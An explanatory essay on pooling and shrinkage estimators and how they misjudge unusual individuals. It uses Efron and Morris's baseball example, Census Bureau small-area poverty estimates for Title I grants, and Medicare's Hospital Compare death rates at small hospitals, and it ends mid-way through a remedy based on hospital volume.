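# Pooling Similar Individuals to Stabilize Estimates, and the Errors This Introduces

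## How pooling trades one kind of error for another

Pooling means estimating something about one individual partly from data on others that look similar. The individual can be a person, a hospital, a county or a single example in a training set. Statisticians pool when they have too little data on the individual to trust an estimate from it alone, as with a small hospital that treats a dozen heart attacks a year, or a county where a national survey reached thirty households. The statistician John Tukey called this "borrowing strength", and it is often called *shrinkage* in the literature because it pulls estimates toward a common centre. Statistical agencies use it to estimate county poverty rates, and others use it to rate hospitals and teachers. AI developers face the same problem when they judge people who have labelled only a few items, or score training data by the group.

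Pooling lowers the average error, but it adds error for individuals who differ from their group. It makes a good hospital among mediocre ones look mediocre, and does the same to a bad one.

### Three estimates and their errors

Suppose an individual has a true value t, such as a batter's real chance of getting a hit. A *direct estimate* y of that value uses only the individual's own data, here a handful of observations. *Variance* measures how much an estimate scatters from one sample to the next, and V denotes the variance of the direct estimate. *Bias* is the average gap between an estimate and the truth over repeated samples, and the direct estimates here have none. The *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance, so for the direct estimate it is just the variance, V.

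*Complete pooling* uses the group mean m as the estimate for every member of a group, regardless of y. If the group is large, m hardly changes from sample to sample, so its variance is close to zero. The remaining error is bias. For an individual whose true value is a distance d from the mean, the squared bias is d², and more data on the group will not reduce it.

*Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two:

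estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·m

Subtract the truth and two pieces remain. One is w(y − t), the noise scaled down, which contributes w²V. The other is (1 − w)(m − t), a fixed pull toward the group, which contributes (1 − w)²d². The mean squared error is therefore

(1 − w)²d² + w²V

and setting w to 1 or to 0 gives back the direct estimate or complete pooling.

The best weight depends on how much the members of the group really differ. Let A be the variance of their true values around m, so that d² averages A. The average error across the group is then (1 − w)²A + w²V, and a little calculus puts its minimum at

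w = A/(A + V)

where the average error is AV/(A + V), smaller than either A or V. Noisy data make V large and shift the estimate toward the group. Members who differ a lot make A large and shift it back toward the individual's own record. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, prove that this weighting has the smallest mean squared error of any linear rule that is right on average across the group. The proof uses only means and variances, so it does not need true values that follow a bell curve.

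### Who comes out worse

All of that concerns the average. For one individual, partial pooling beats the direct estimate only if (1 − w)²d² + w²V is less than V. Moving w²V across and dividing by (1 − w)² turns the condition into d² < V(1 + w)/(1 − w), and putting in the best weight simplifies it to

d² < 2A + V

Beyond that distance from the group mean, the individual would have been better off alone.

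When V = A = 0.25, the noise in a direct estimate is as large as the real differences between individuals, and the weight is one half. The table gives the mean squared error in this case for individuals at several distances from the mean.

| Distance d from the group mean | Direct estimate | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 (one standard deviation) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
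| 0.87 (break-even) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 (three standard deviations) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.625 |
| Average over the group | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Partial pooling halves the average error, from 0.25 to 0.125, but raises the error for the individual at d = 1.5 to 0.625, two and a half times that of the direct estimate. If the true values follow a normal distribution, about 8% of the group lie beyond the break-even distance, where pooling increases error. This share varies with the ratio of V to A. It approaches 16% when the data are plentiful, though pooling then changes little for anyone. It drops to about 1.4% when V is four times A, because the direct estimate is then so noisy that pooling improves on it even for most unusual individuals.

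The two kinds of error also affect individuals differently. At d = 1.5, the pooled estimate is too low by 0.75 on average, and this bias accounts for nine tenths of the mean squared error. The average shortfall would be the same next year with equally thin data. Even individuals who gain from pooling have some bias. For someone one standard deviation above the mean, pooling halves the mean squared error but makes the estimate 0.25 too low on average. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) describes shrinkage as a deliberate bias accepted for the sake of the group's results.

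### The James–Stein result

The calculation above took m and A as given. In practice the same short records have to supply both, and it is not obvious that the gain survives. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that it does, and in 1961 he and his student Willard James published a simple formula. For k individuals whose direct estimates all have variance V, the version that shrinks toward their observed average ȳ is

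estimate = ȳ + (1 − (k − 3)V/S)·(y − ȳ)

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the direct estimates from ȳ. Direct estimates spread out more than the true values behind them, since each carries its own noise. Their variance is A + V. S measures that total spread, which lets (k − 3)V/S stand in for V/(A + V), the weight on the group.

The theorem is that this rule has a lower expected total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true values are, if the observations are independent and normal. It requires at least three individuals when the *shrinkage target* (the value toward which the estimates move) is a point fixed in advance, and at least four when it is the group's own average. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof. With V = 1 and a fixed target, the expected total squared error is k for the direct estimates and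 k minus the average of (k − 2)²/S for the James–Stein rule, where S is now measured from the target. The subtracted term is positive for any true values.

Having to estimate m and A increases the error slightly. With 18 individuals and V = A, Datta and Ghosh's formula gives an average error that is 58% of the direct estimate's, compared with 50% if m and A were known exactly.

The guarantee applies only to the total error across individuals. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson point out in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that for each individual there are true values at which shrinkage does worse than the direct estimate. The textbook chapter shows this in a simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00, drawing data a thousand times. Shrinkage improved the estimates for the first nine and cut the total error from 10.12 to 8.13, but the error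 for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

Pooling can raise one individual's expected error to about k/4 times that of the direct estimate, so the possible harm grows with the size of the pool. This happens when all the members are nearly identical except one, who is about √k standard errors from the rest. That distance is large enough for the pull toward the group to do damage, but too small to raise S by much and weaken the pull.

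### Eighteen baseball players

The standard demonstration on real data is Efron and Morris's *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975), which predicts players' batting averages (hits divided by official attempts, or at-bats) for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. Efron and Morris wanted at least one player they already knew to be exceptional, as a hard case for the method, and chose Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh, who had 18 hits in 45 at-bats. The formula requires equal variances, and hence equal numbers of at-bats, so they added the 17 other players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 in either of two weekly tables. The 18 players averaged .265.

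After a transformation that gives every player's average a variance of about 1, the estimated weight on the group mean was 0.791, so each player's own record counted for only 21% of his estimate. Total squared error on that scale was 17.56 for the direct estimates and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates, a 3.5-fold reduction. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) also includes complete pooling in the comparison. On the ordinary batting-average scale, it reports mean squared errors of 0.00418 for the direct estimates, 0.00120 for partial pooling, and 0.00135 for predicting the group mean for everybody, so most of the gain was possible without using the individual records.

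| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Shrinkage improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 hitters and worsened them for Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Thurman Munson had the most to gain, because he looked like one of the worst hitters in the sample early in the season but finished as one of the best. Shrinkage halved his error on the transformed scale, though it was still the largest of the 18.

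Their cases differ. Swoboda and Rodriguez were ordinary hitters whose first 45 at-bats happened to land close to their later averages, and pooling moved a lucky guess away from the truth. Clemente is the one the theory warns about, yet his result was nearly a tie. The direct estimate was .054 too high and the pooled one .056 too low. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, reworked the example without the transformation and got .294 for him, which is slightly closer than .400. The break-even formula suggests why it was so close. On the transformed scale A is about 0.26 and V is 1, so pooling should stop paying at a distance of roughly 1.24, and Clemente's average for the rest of the season lies about 1.2 from the group mean. By this rough reckoning all 18 players were inside the line. (The averages for the rest of the season contain noise too, so nobody should lean on the second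 decimal.)

That near-tie should not reassure a player like Clemente, whom the method would consistently underestimate. His hot start hid this in 1970 by making the direct estimate too high. Efron uses the term "Clemente problem" for the way a low total error can conceal poor results for genuinely unusual cases. Pericchi and Pérez note that assuming a larger A does not solve it, since that weakens the pull on everyone in the same proportion, though other methods shrink unusual individuals less. An extreme member also affects the estimates for the rest of the group. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) reruns the example with an even better record for Clemente, which inflates S, so the James–Stein formula shrinks everybody less and the other 17 players lose some of their gain in accuracy.

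Pooling can also reduce the uncertainty around each estimate. Albert (2024), in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, recounts that Morris later used the pooled model to compute intervals for the same players. These intervals were much shorter than the classical ones and contained all 18 later averages, while the classical intervals contained 17. A recent reanalysis, *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025), used a different interval method, and its intervals also contained all 18.

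### Exchangeability

Efron and Morris already knew from Clemente's record in other years that he was an exceptional hitter, but their formula did not use that knowledge. It treated the 18 players as *exchangeable*, which means that nothing known beforehand gives a reason to expect any one of them to be better or worse than another. Exchangeable players may still differ enormously in ability, but the forecaster cannot say in advance which are better.

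Exchangeability is therefore a judgment about what the forecaster knows, and two people can reasonably disagree about the same 18 players. For someone who has never followed baseball, the players are exchangeable, and pulling Clemente's estimate most of the way to .265 is a sensible use of thin evidence. A fan who does the same ignores the evidence from fifteen years of Clemente's career.

*In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) shows, in a larger test, how a poorly chosen pool can increase error. It used first-half records from the 2005 season to predict second-half batting averages for the 567 major league players with at least 11 first-half at-bats. If the error from using each player's own first-half average is set to 1, predicting the overall mean for everyone had an error of 0.85, and a James–Stein rule had an error of 0.53. But two other shrinkage methods, both of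 which assume a single bell curve of ability, had errors of 0.88 and 0.90, worse than ignoring the individual records. The pool combined pitchers, whom teams do not choose for their batting and who averaged .153, with other players, who averaged .255, so a common target of .240 was wrong for both groups. Players with more at-bats also tended to hit better, which led the two weaker methods to underestimate A, the variance in true ability, and shrink the estimates too much.

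Anyone who knows a player's position has reason to expect pitchers to hit worse, so the 567 players were never exchangeable. Exchangeability is much easier to defend within each group, pitchers and non-pitchers. Once Brown separated the two, the group mean alone predicted about as well as any of the shrinkage methods. With only one month of records, the group mean was the best choice. With five months, the direct estimates for non-pitchers did almost as well as their group mean, and some of the partly pooled estimates did noticeably better than either.

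Many problems lack the obvious dividing line that baseball has. Efron describes brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, compared at 15,443 locations, with a test that limits the expected share of false positives to 10%. Analysing all the locations together flagged 198 of them. Testing the front and back halves of the brain separately flagged 281 in the front and none in the back. The dividing line was arbitrary, and the data alone did not show which locations were relevant to each other. Efron does not claim to know which analysis is right.

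The James–Stein theorem does not require exchangeability, so it holds even for unrelated quantities. When Efron and Morris added the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the batting averages, shrinkage still reduced the expected total error. Vassend and colleagues argue that pooling unrelated quantities gains very little unless their true values happen to lie close together, and that a forecaster who expects them to be close already holds a belief that links them. They also argue that a forecaster who cares about the total error has a reason to shrink, while one who cares about each case for its own sake does not. They report an objection from the econometrician Aris Spanos, who would rule out any biased estimator because estimation is supposed to pinpoint the truth. They reply that no estimator can be relied on to do that with finite data, so it is reasonable to prefer a smaller expected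 error. That seems right for an agency that answers for the whole table, but it is a weaker answer to the one hospital or teacher on the wrong side of the break-even distance, who has no stake in the total.

### Complete pooling inside clusters

Splitting pitchers from other players works because everybody knows who the pitchers are. Often there is no such label, so an algorithm has to group individuals by measured similarity. Each group is called a *cluster*, and the simplest way to use it is to give every member the cluster's mean. The individual's own data then drop out of the estimate. Errors arise because members differ from their cluster's mean and because the algorithm puts some individuals in the wrong cluster.

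Return to the group with V = A = 0.25. Suppose it consists of two equally large clusters with means 0.8 apart and a variance of 0.09 inside each (the gap between the means accounts for the other 0.16). With perfect sorting, complete pooling inside clusters has an average error of 0.09, which beats the 0.125 of partial pooling across the whole group. Now let the algorithm put a tenth of each cluster's members in the other one, at random. The intruders drag each computed mean 0.08 toward the other, which barely matters to the members in the right place: their error rises to about 0.096. A misplaced member gets the mean of the wrong cluster and has an expected error of about 0.61, more than twice that of a direct estimate. The average over everyone is now 0.148. In general it equals

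W + p(1 − p)D²

where W is the variance inside a cluster, D the distance between the two means and p the share misplaced. In this example the advantage over partial pooling has gone once about 6% of members are in the wrong cluster.

Assuming that grouping mistakes are random is a simplification. An algorithm that sorts people by something closely tied to the quantity of interest will mostly misplace borderline members, whose estimates suffer less, while one that sorts by surface features can misplace anyone. In the baseball data, a typical pitcher misplaced among the other players would get a predicted batting average of .255 instead of .153. The squared error of that prediction is more than three times that of a direct estimate from 45 at-bats.

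Under complete pooling, more data on a misplaced individual would not reduce his error. Under partial pooling, the weight on his own record rises as the record grows, so a mistaken grouping gradually stops mattering. In the two-cluster example, a hundred times as many observations would lower V to 0.0025 and raise the weight on the individual's own data to 0.99. With complete pooling, a misplaced member would still have an error of 0.61.

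## Poverty estimates for American states and counties

The 18 baseball players had 45 at-bats each, but a national survey reaches hundreds of households in some counties and none in most. The Current Population Survey, which supplies the official US poverty rate, covered about 50,000 households in March 1996. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluations of County Estimates* (2000), more than half were in the 199 counties with at least 250,000 people, while the 525 smallest counties had 933 households in total. Even when the surveys for 1989 to 1991 were combined, 1,867 of the 3,141 counties had no household in the sample, and another 246 had some households but no poor school-age child. Statisticians design such surveys to be accurate for much larger areas, and a sample big enough for every county would cost far too much.

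Federal law requires a poverty figure for every county and school district. Title I, a federal programme for schools with poor pupils, distributes its money largely according to the number of poor children in each place. The Census Bureau's *Collaboration Is Key to Producing Timely School District Poverty Estimates* (2016) put the total at over $15 billion for the following school year. The Department of Education used to rely on the last decennial census, so its figures could be a decade old. Congress then required newer figures, for counties from the 1997–98 school year and for districts from 1999–2000, according to a Census Bureau history of the programme. The Bureau produces its Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates to meet that requirement, and states and local governments also use them to distribute their own funds.

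### The Fay–Herriot model

The estimates are based on a model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate income per head in places with fewer than 1,000 people. According to Datta and Ghosh, they used tax returns, housing data from the previous census and the income of the surrounding county. Unlike the baseball calculation, their model gives each area its own sampling variance and shrinks each estimate toward a prediction from that area's records instead of toward one overall average.

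For each area, the model has three parts:

- The survey gives a direct estimate y, which equals the true value t plus sampling noise. The noise has variance V, which differs between areas and which the model treats as known.
- A regression across all the areas gives a prediction r of the true value from administrative records.
- The true value differs from the prediction by an *area effect*, t − r, which has variance A across areas.

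The estimate is then the same weighted average as before, with r in place of the group mean:

estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·r, where w = A/(A + V)

An area with no sampled households gets the regression prediction alone, as most counties did in the 1990s.

Good records make A small. As with the batting averages, the squared distance by which a survey result misses its target, here the prediction, should average about A + V. Fay and Herriot looked for the A at which

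the sum over areas of (y − r)²/(A + V) = k − p

where k is the number of areas and p the number of regression coefficients. Changing A also changes the regression, so the calculation goes back and forth between them until both settle.

*A New Model Variance Estimator for an Area Level Small Area Model* (Hirose and Lahiri, 2017) applies the model to the percentage of school-age children in poverty in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The regression uses tax returns, food stamp data and figures from the previous census. In 1993 California had the most precise survey result, with a variance of 2.16, or a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The published weights imply that the model variance A was about 1.70, so California's survey result had a weight of 1.70/(1.70 + 2.16) = 0.44. Suppose, using invented rates, that the survey had put California at 25% and the regression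 had predicted 22%. The estimate would be 22 + 0.44 × 3 = 23.3%. The District of Columbia's survey result had a variance of 38.2, so its weight was only 0.04, and the same two rates would have given an estimate of 22.1%.

The gains from pooling are just as uneven. For the District of Columbia, Hirose and Lahiri's estimates of the mean squared error after pooling range from 4.1 to 5.0, compared with 38.2 for the survey alone. For California, the state with the best data, they range from 1.6 to 2.2, compared with 2.16 for the survey alone, so pooling did little there.

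### When the estimated spread falls to zero

In the 1992 data, the misses were no larger than sampling noise could explain. The equation for A then has no positive solution, and the convention is to set A to zero. Hirose and Lahiri used a likelihood method instead, and it also gave zero. When A is zero, w is zero for every state, whatever the quality of its survey. California's survey result, with a standard error of 1.4 points, therefore had the same zero weight as the District's, with a standard error of 5.6 points. The regression alone determined all 51 estimates, which statisticians call *overshrinkage*.

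An estimate of zero for A does not show that the regression is perfect. Hirose and Lahiri simulated 15 states with a true A of 15.94, at which each state's own survey should have received between a third and just over half of the weight. The standard method still estimated A as zero in 12.4% of the runs. A zero estimate can also distort the reported uncertainty. For 1992, one widely used formula gave California's pooled estimate a mean squared error of 2.82, higher than both the 1.88 for its unpooled survey result and the 1.91 the formula gave the District of Columbia.

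In 1983 Carl Morris suggested replacing the estimated weight on the regression with (k − p − 2)/(k − 1) whenever that estimate is 1. With 51 areas and five coefficients the replacement is 0.88, so every state's own result gets a weight of 12%, however reliable that result is. Later methods multiply the likelihood by a factor that equals zero when A does, so the best-fitting A is always positive. Hirose and Lahiri choose that factor separately for each area, aiming to get the weight right on average. For 1992 their method gives California's survey a weight of 28%, Hawaii's about 1% and the District's 0.3%.

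Oddly, this produces 51 different estimates of a single quantity, A. They accept this because the final figures depend on the weights rather than on A itself. In their simulation, though, the repaired estimates were hardly more accurate than the standard ones, so the repair is easier to defend as a safeguard for states with good surveys than as a way to lower the average error. Another option is a Bayesian analysis, which averages over all plausible values of A instead of picking one. Datta and Ghosh report that the Census Bureau measures the uncertainty of its poverty estimates this way.

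### Unusual areas and noisy ones

The Clemente problem remains even when A is positive. The weight w depends on A and V but not on the survey result, so the model closes the same fraction of the gap between survey and prediction whether the gap is two points or twenty. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, trace this to the assumption that area effects follow a normal distribution. A surprising result could come from an odd sample or an odd county. When both noise and area effects are normal, the model always divides the gap between noise and area effect in the ratio V to A, so even a huge gap never counts as a sign that the county is unusual.

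Efron and Morris had proposed a remedy in the early 1970s, the *limited translation* estimator. It shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set number of standard errors, c, from the individual's own result. With c = 1, Clemente's .400 could fall by at most .066, to .334, which is much closer to his later .346 than the James–Stein estimate of .290. If the target and the weight are taken as given, the cap also limits the expected squared error for any individual to (1 + c²)V, or twice that of the direct estimate when c = 1, whereas without a cap this error has no limit. The cap reduces the gain from shrinkage for ordinary individuals whose results happen to be extreme, and someone has to choose c.

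The *horseshoe prior*, which dates from 2010, changes the assumed distribution of area effects instead. It gives each area its own spread, drawn from a distribution that produces mostly small values and occasionally a very large one. Before any data arrive, the implied weights are concentrated near 0 and near 1, and this U shape gives the prior its name. Survey results close to their predictions are pulled strongly toward them. Bhadra and Polson show that for a result far from its prediction, the pull is roughly 2V divided by the gap, so it weakens as the gap grows. If V = 1, A = 1 and a survey result is 10 standard errors from the prediction, the standard model moves the result by 5, limited translation with c = 1 moves it by 1, and the horseshoe moves it by about 0.2.

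Bhadra and Polson compared the horseshoe with the standard model and with *spatial smoothing*, which also pulls each area's estimate toward those of its neighbours. They simulated 49 areas on a grid under three patterns of area effects, 100 times each. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of the direct estimates' mean squared error.

| True area effects | Standard model | Spatial smoothing | Horseshoe |
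|---|---|---|---|
| Six areas far from their predictions, the rest on them | 66% | 69% | 42% |
| Smooth variation across the map | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| Normal, unrelated to location | 38% | 40% | 43% |

The advantage depends on how unusual the six areas are. When their effects were about the size of the noise, the three methods did equally well. When the effects were six times that size, the horseshoe had well under half the error of the other two. Under the other two patterns, it had the largest error, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% or 88% of the time.

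The horseshoe also did badly on real data, at least by one measure. Lip cancer rates in 56 Scottish districts vary smoothly across the map. When Bhadra and Polson hid some districts and predicted them from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.42 for spatial smoothing, 0.67 for the standard model and 0.83 for the horseshoe, slightly worse than the 0.81 from predicting the overall mean. Because this test hides a district's own data, it cannot show the benefit of giving those data more weight. The horseshoe also identified five districts with unusually high or low rates. In simulations with a few exceptional areas, its weights ranked a randomly chosen exceptional area above an ordinary one about 95% of the time. That makes it useful for finding places to investigate, even where another method gives better estimates.

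Bhadra and Polson's formula conflicts with their claim that the horseshoe also protects against a misreported survey figure. An estimate that follows an extreme result almost exactly will follow a typing error almost exactly too. The standard model would at least halve the error's effect when V is larger than A.

Both remedies identify unusual areas by comparing each area's gap with V, so they need V to be right. The National Research Council panel concluded that the Bureau's method for calculating V for the counties was incorrect, because the misses, after scaling by their supposed standard errors, grew with sample size when they should have stayed constant. *Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances* (Tamae and Kubokawa, 2018) treats each V as a noisy estimate and shrinks it as well, toward a value estimated from all the areas.

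### Too little spread, and totals that do not add up

Even when each estimate is as accurate as possible, the estimates as a set misrepresent the spread of the true values. Direct estimates vary more than the true values, as in the baseball example, while pooled estimates vary less. The variance of the pooled estimates around the predictions is w²(A + V), which simplifies to wA, while that of the true values is A.

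This matters whenever money depends on a threshold, as it does in Title I, where a poverty rate of 15% qualifies a place for an extra "concentration grant". Imagine 1,000 counties with a predicted rate of 12%, true rates that vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, and surveys with a standard error of 2 points. If everything is normal, about 67 counties are truly above 15%. The direct estimates put 144 there, and the pooled estimates only 17. (With a predicted rate above the threshold, pooling errs in the other direction and puts too many counties over it.)

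A *constrained* estimator stretches the pooled estimates out until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true values. In this example, it raises the weight on each county's own survey from w = 0.5 to √w = 0.71. The average squared error rises from 2.0 to 2.3, still far below the 4.0 of the direct estimates, and the expected number of counties estimated to be above 15% is the correct 67. But only about 29 of those 67 would truly be above 15%. Stretching does not change the order of the counties, so it doesn't help a grant program select the right ones.

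*Benchmarking* deals with a different mismatch. Pooled estimates for small areas generally do not add up to the direct estimate for the larger area that contains them, even though that larger estimate is usually reliable. Tamae and Kubokawa use a correction that adds to each area

(its share of the population) × (the shortfall in the total)/(the sum of the squared shares)

This correction restores the total with the smallest sum of squared changes, but it changes the largest areas most, even though they tend to have the best data. The Census Bureau instead multiplied every county estimate in a state by the same factor, a procedure called *raking*, so that the counties added up to the state estimate and the states to the national one. If a state's counties sum to 9,500 poor children and the state estimate is 10,000, each county goes up by 5.3%. Neither correction restores the lost spread,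 and raking also passes any error in the state estimate on to every county.

### Errors measured against a census

The 1990 census's long questionnaire asked about one in six households for their income, and the panel used the answers to check model estimates for 1989. The version the Bureau adopted was off by an average of 268 children per county, about 11% of the 2,500 poor school-age children in an average county. Its average percentage error across counties was 16.4%. Carrying forward each county's share from the 1980 census, as the grant formula used to do, gave average errors of 570 children and 30%. The model put 88% of counties on the same side of the 15% line as the census did, and nearly 400 on the wrong side.

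The errors were systematic. The table shows the total error for several kinds of county as a percentage of the census count of poor children.

| Kind of county | Error of the adopted model |
|---|---|
| Child poverty rate fell by more than 3 points in the 1980s | +10.4% |
| Child poverty rate rose by 6.5 points or more | −5.2% |
| In the Pacific states | +6.5% |
| At least a quarter Hispanic | +4.6% |
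| Rural, dependent on manufacturing | −5.9% |
| In a metropolitan area but not its central county | −5.0% |

Pooling would be expected to produce the errors in the first two rows. A regression fitted to all the counties predicts too little change for those that changed most, so places where poverty rose sharply looked less poor than they were. The Pacific error came from the state model through raking, and was identical in all four versions of the county model that the panel tested. Some of the remaining differences may not be errors, because the census was also a sample and measured poverty differently from the survey. Although the panel had only this one census to test against, it argued that a consistent error for one kind of county can matter more than the average error, because the same places may lose money every year.

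The Bureau could fix the cause of one such error. An early version of the model overestimated child poverty by 14% in counties where at least a tenth of residents lived in dormitories, barracks and other group quarters. The model estimated the number of young people in families too poor to file taxes by subtracting the children listed on tax returns from the population under 21. Parents may list students and soldiers under 21 on a return filed in another county, so college and garrison towns appeared to have many non-filing families. Using the population under 18 instead changed the error to −3%. The average percentage error across all counties rose slightly, from 15.4% to 16.4%, but the panel still preferred the new version.

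School districts were harder to estimate because half of the 15,226 districts had fewer than 5,000 people, and neither tax nor food stamp records identified the district. The National Research Council's *School District Estimates* (2000) describes how the Bureau gave each district the same share of its county's poor children as in the last census. If a county's estimate fell from 1,600 to 1,200, a district with 240 of the original children got 180. This method pools the change since the census completely, so every district gets its county's rate of change, even if all the improvement happened in one of them.

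In a test on 8,810 districts that used 1980 shares to estimate the number of poor children in 1989, the average percentage error was 60%. Replacing the county estimates with the census's own county totals lowered it only to 55%, so the county model caused little of the error. Much of the apparent error was noise in the census figures, which for the smallest districts had standard errors averaging more than half of the estimate. The panel's other measure, the average absolute error as a percentage of the average number of poor children, was 17% for districts of at least 40,000 people and 43% for the smallest. The method also overestimated the number of poor children in districts with shrinking populations and underestimated it in growing ones.

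The Census Bureau now builds its state and county models on the much larger American Community Survey. Its school district estimates draw on that survey, tax data and the county estimates, according to the Bureau's *2010 - 2024 Overview of School District Estimates*.

### Redrawing the boundaries

A district's estimate also depends on where the county lines run, even if the same families live there. More than a quarter of districts crossed a county line in 1990, and the Bureau estimated each part from its own county and added the parts together. If child poverty fell by 25% in one county and rose by 25% in the county next door, the estimate for a district that started with 240 poor children would be 180 if it lay wholly in the first county, 300 if it lay wholly in the second, and 240 if the border divided its poor children equally.

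Merging areas changes the estimates even when each has its own survey data. Suppose two equally large neighbouring areas both have a predicted rate of 14% and survey results of 22% and 18%, and that A and V are both 4. The survey result and the prediction get equal weight in each area, so the estimates are 18% and 16%, an average of 17%. If the areas merge, the combined survey result is 20% and its variance, V, drops to 2. The model uses the same A for areas of every size, so the survey's weight rises to two thirds and the merged area's estimate is 18%.

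Combining districts can also change which children live in a district above a poverty threshold, an effect no estimator can remove. If two districts with 1,000 children each have true poverty rates of 20% and 8%, the first is above the 15% threshold, but the combined district, at 14%, is below it. Changes to districts are common enough to matter. In the 1990 file, 416 districts had no counterpart in 1980. Even among districts that kept their identification numbers, 6% had a count of school-age children that changed by at least 5% when the Bureau recounted the 1990 census within the 1995–96 boundaries.

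## Death rates at small hospitals

The Census Bureau's models pull each county's estimate toward a prediction made from that county's own tax and food stamp records. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, rated hospitals with a model that pulled all their estimates toward the same national value. The ratings it published on its website, Hospital Compare, included the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days of arriving at each hospital. Death rates tend to be higher at hospitals that treat few heart attacks. The model pulled those hospitals' estimates most strongly toward the national value, so it made many of them look safer than they were.

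Raw death rates were no real alternative to pooling, because they are unstable at small hospitals. At a hospital with ten patients, one death more or less moves the raw rate by ten percentage points. George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, analysed 377,615 heart attack cases at 4,289 hospitals between July 2009 and December 2011. Hospitals had between 1 and 2,782 patients, with a median of 79, and about 15% of all patients died within 30 days.

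### The Hospital Compare model

The model is a logistic regression, which works with the log-odds of death, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the patient's probability of dying. For each patient,

log-odds of death = hospital effect + patient's risk factors

The risk factors include age, diabetes and earlier heart attacks. The hospital effect covers whatever makes one hospital more dangerous than another for patients in the same condition. The model is *hierarchical*, meaning that it treats the hospital effects as draws from a single normal distribution, which it estimates from all the hospitals together. As with the counties, the estimates based on the least data end up closest to the target, which here is the mean of that distribution.

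The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, then converted the result into a rate:

published rate = (predicted deaths / expected deaths) × national rate

The predicted and expected numbers of deaths both refer to the hospital's own patients, but the predicted number uses the hospital's estimated effect, while the expected number assumes an average hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that 9 of a hospital's 40 patients died and 6 would have died at an average hospital. The raw ratio is 1.5, which, multiplied by the national rate of 15%, gives a death rate of 22.5%. If pooling lowers the predicted number to 6.3, the published rate is 15.75%, barely above the national rate.

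### Adding up the estimates

No one could have detected the error from a single small hospital's data. A hospital with 23 patients would average 5.3 deaths at a death rate of 23% and 6.4 at a rate of 28%. Chance alone moves the count by about two, so the hospital's record is consistent with either rate. A thousand such hospitals together have enough deaths to reveal the error, because the deaths predicted from their estimated rates should add up to roughly the actual total.

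Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) used Medicare claims for 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals to compare the average death rate from the Hospital Compare model with the average from an ordinary logistic regression. At small hospitals, the Hospital Compare figure was significantly below the observed rate. Adding the hospital's volume (its number of Medicare heart attack patients) significantly improved the predictions.

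George and colleagues, including Silber and Rosenbaum, repeated the check on new patients by fitting the models to the first two years of data and testing them on the last six months. In those six months, 1,302 patients went to the 747 hospitals in the lowest fifth by volume, which had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart attack patients in three years. Their average age was 84 and 22% had dementia, compared with an average age of 78 and a dementia rate of 12% at the 753 busiest hospitals, which had each treated at least 467 such patients in three years. For a fair comparison, the team matched each patient from the small hospitals with five similar patients from the busiest ones.

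| | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Hospital Compare model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Target falls steadily with the logarithm of volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |
| Target follows a flexible curve in volume | 29.7% | 20.8% |
| Same, with staffing and other hospital details | 29.6% | 21.0% |

The Hospital Compare model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the observed gap was 8.5. Among the 1,302 patients at small hospitals, 369 died, 68 more than the roughly 301 the model predicted. Chance would typically move such a total by about 16, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

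The model also predicted too many deaths among the matched patients at large hospitals. One mechanism would explain both errors. Small hospitals have high raw death rates partly because their patients are older and sicker. Because the model holds the hospital effects close to a common mean, it attributes nearly all of the excess to the patients and overestimates the risk of being old and sick. It then predicts too many deaths among such patients at large hospitals.

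George and colleagues conclude from this that ratings of individual hospitals, taken together, should agree with any sound general advice that patients would follow without them, such as avoiding hospitals that rarely treat heart attacks. The individual ratings may well improve on that advice.

The check can miss some errors. The matched comparison uses the same recorded risk factors as the model, so if patients at small hospitals were sicker in ways that Medicare's records do not show, both would wrongly attribute the extra deaths to the hospitals. Errors can also cancel within a group. Giving every small hospital the average death rate of small hospitals would produce the right total, no matter how much those hospitals differ from one another. The check also depends on which grouping someone chooses, so estimates that have the right total for each volume group could still be wrong for rural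 hospitals.

### Pulling toward hospitals of similar size

The remedy keeps the shrinkage and changes its target. In the simplest version, the mean of the hospital effects depends on volume:

mean effect = a + b·ln(volume + 1)

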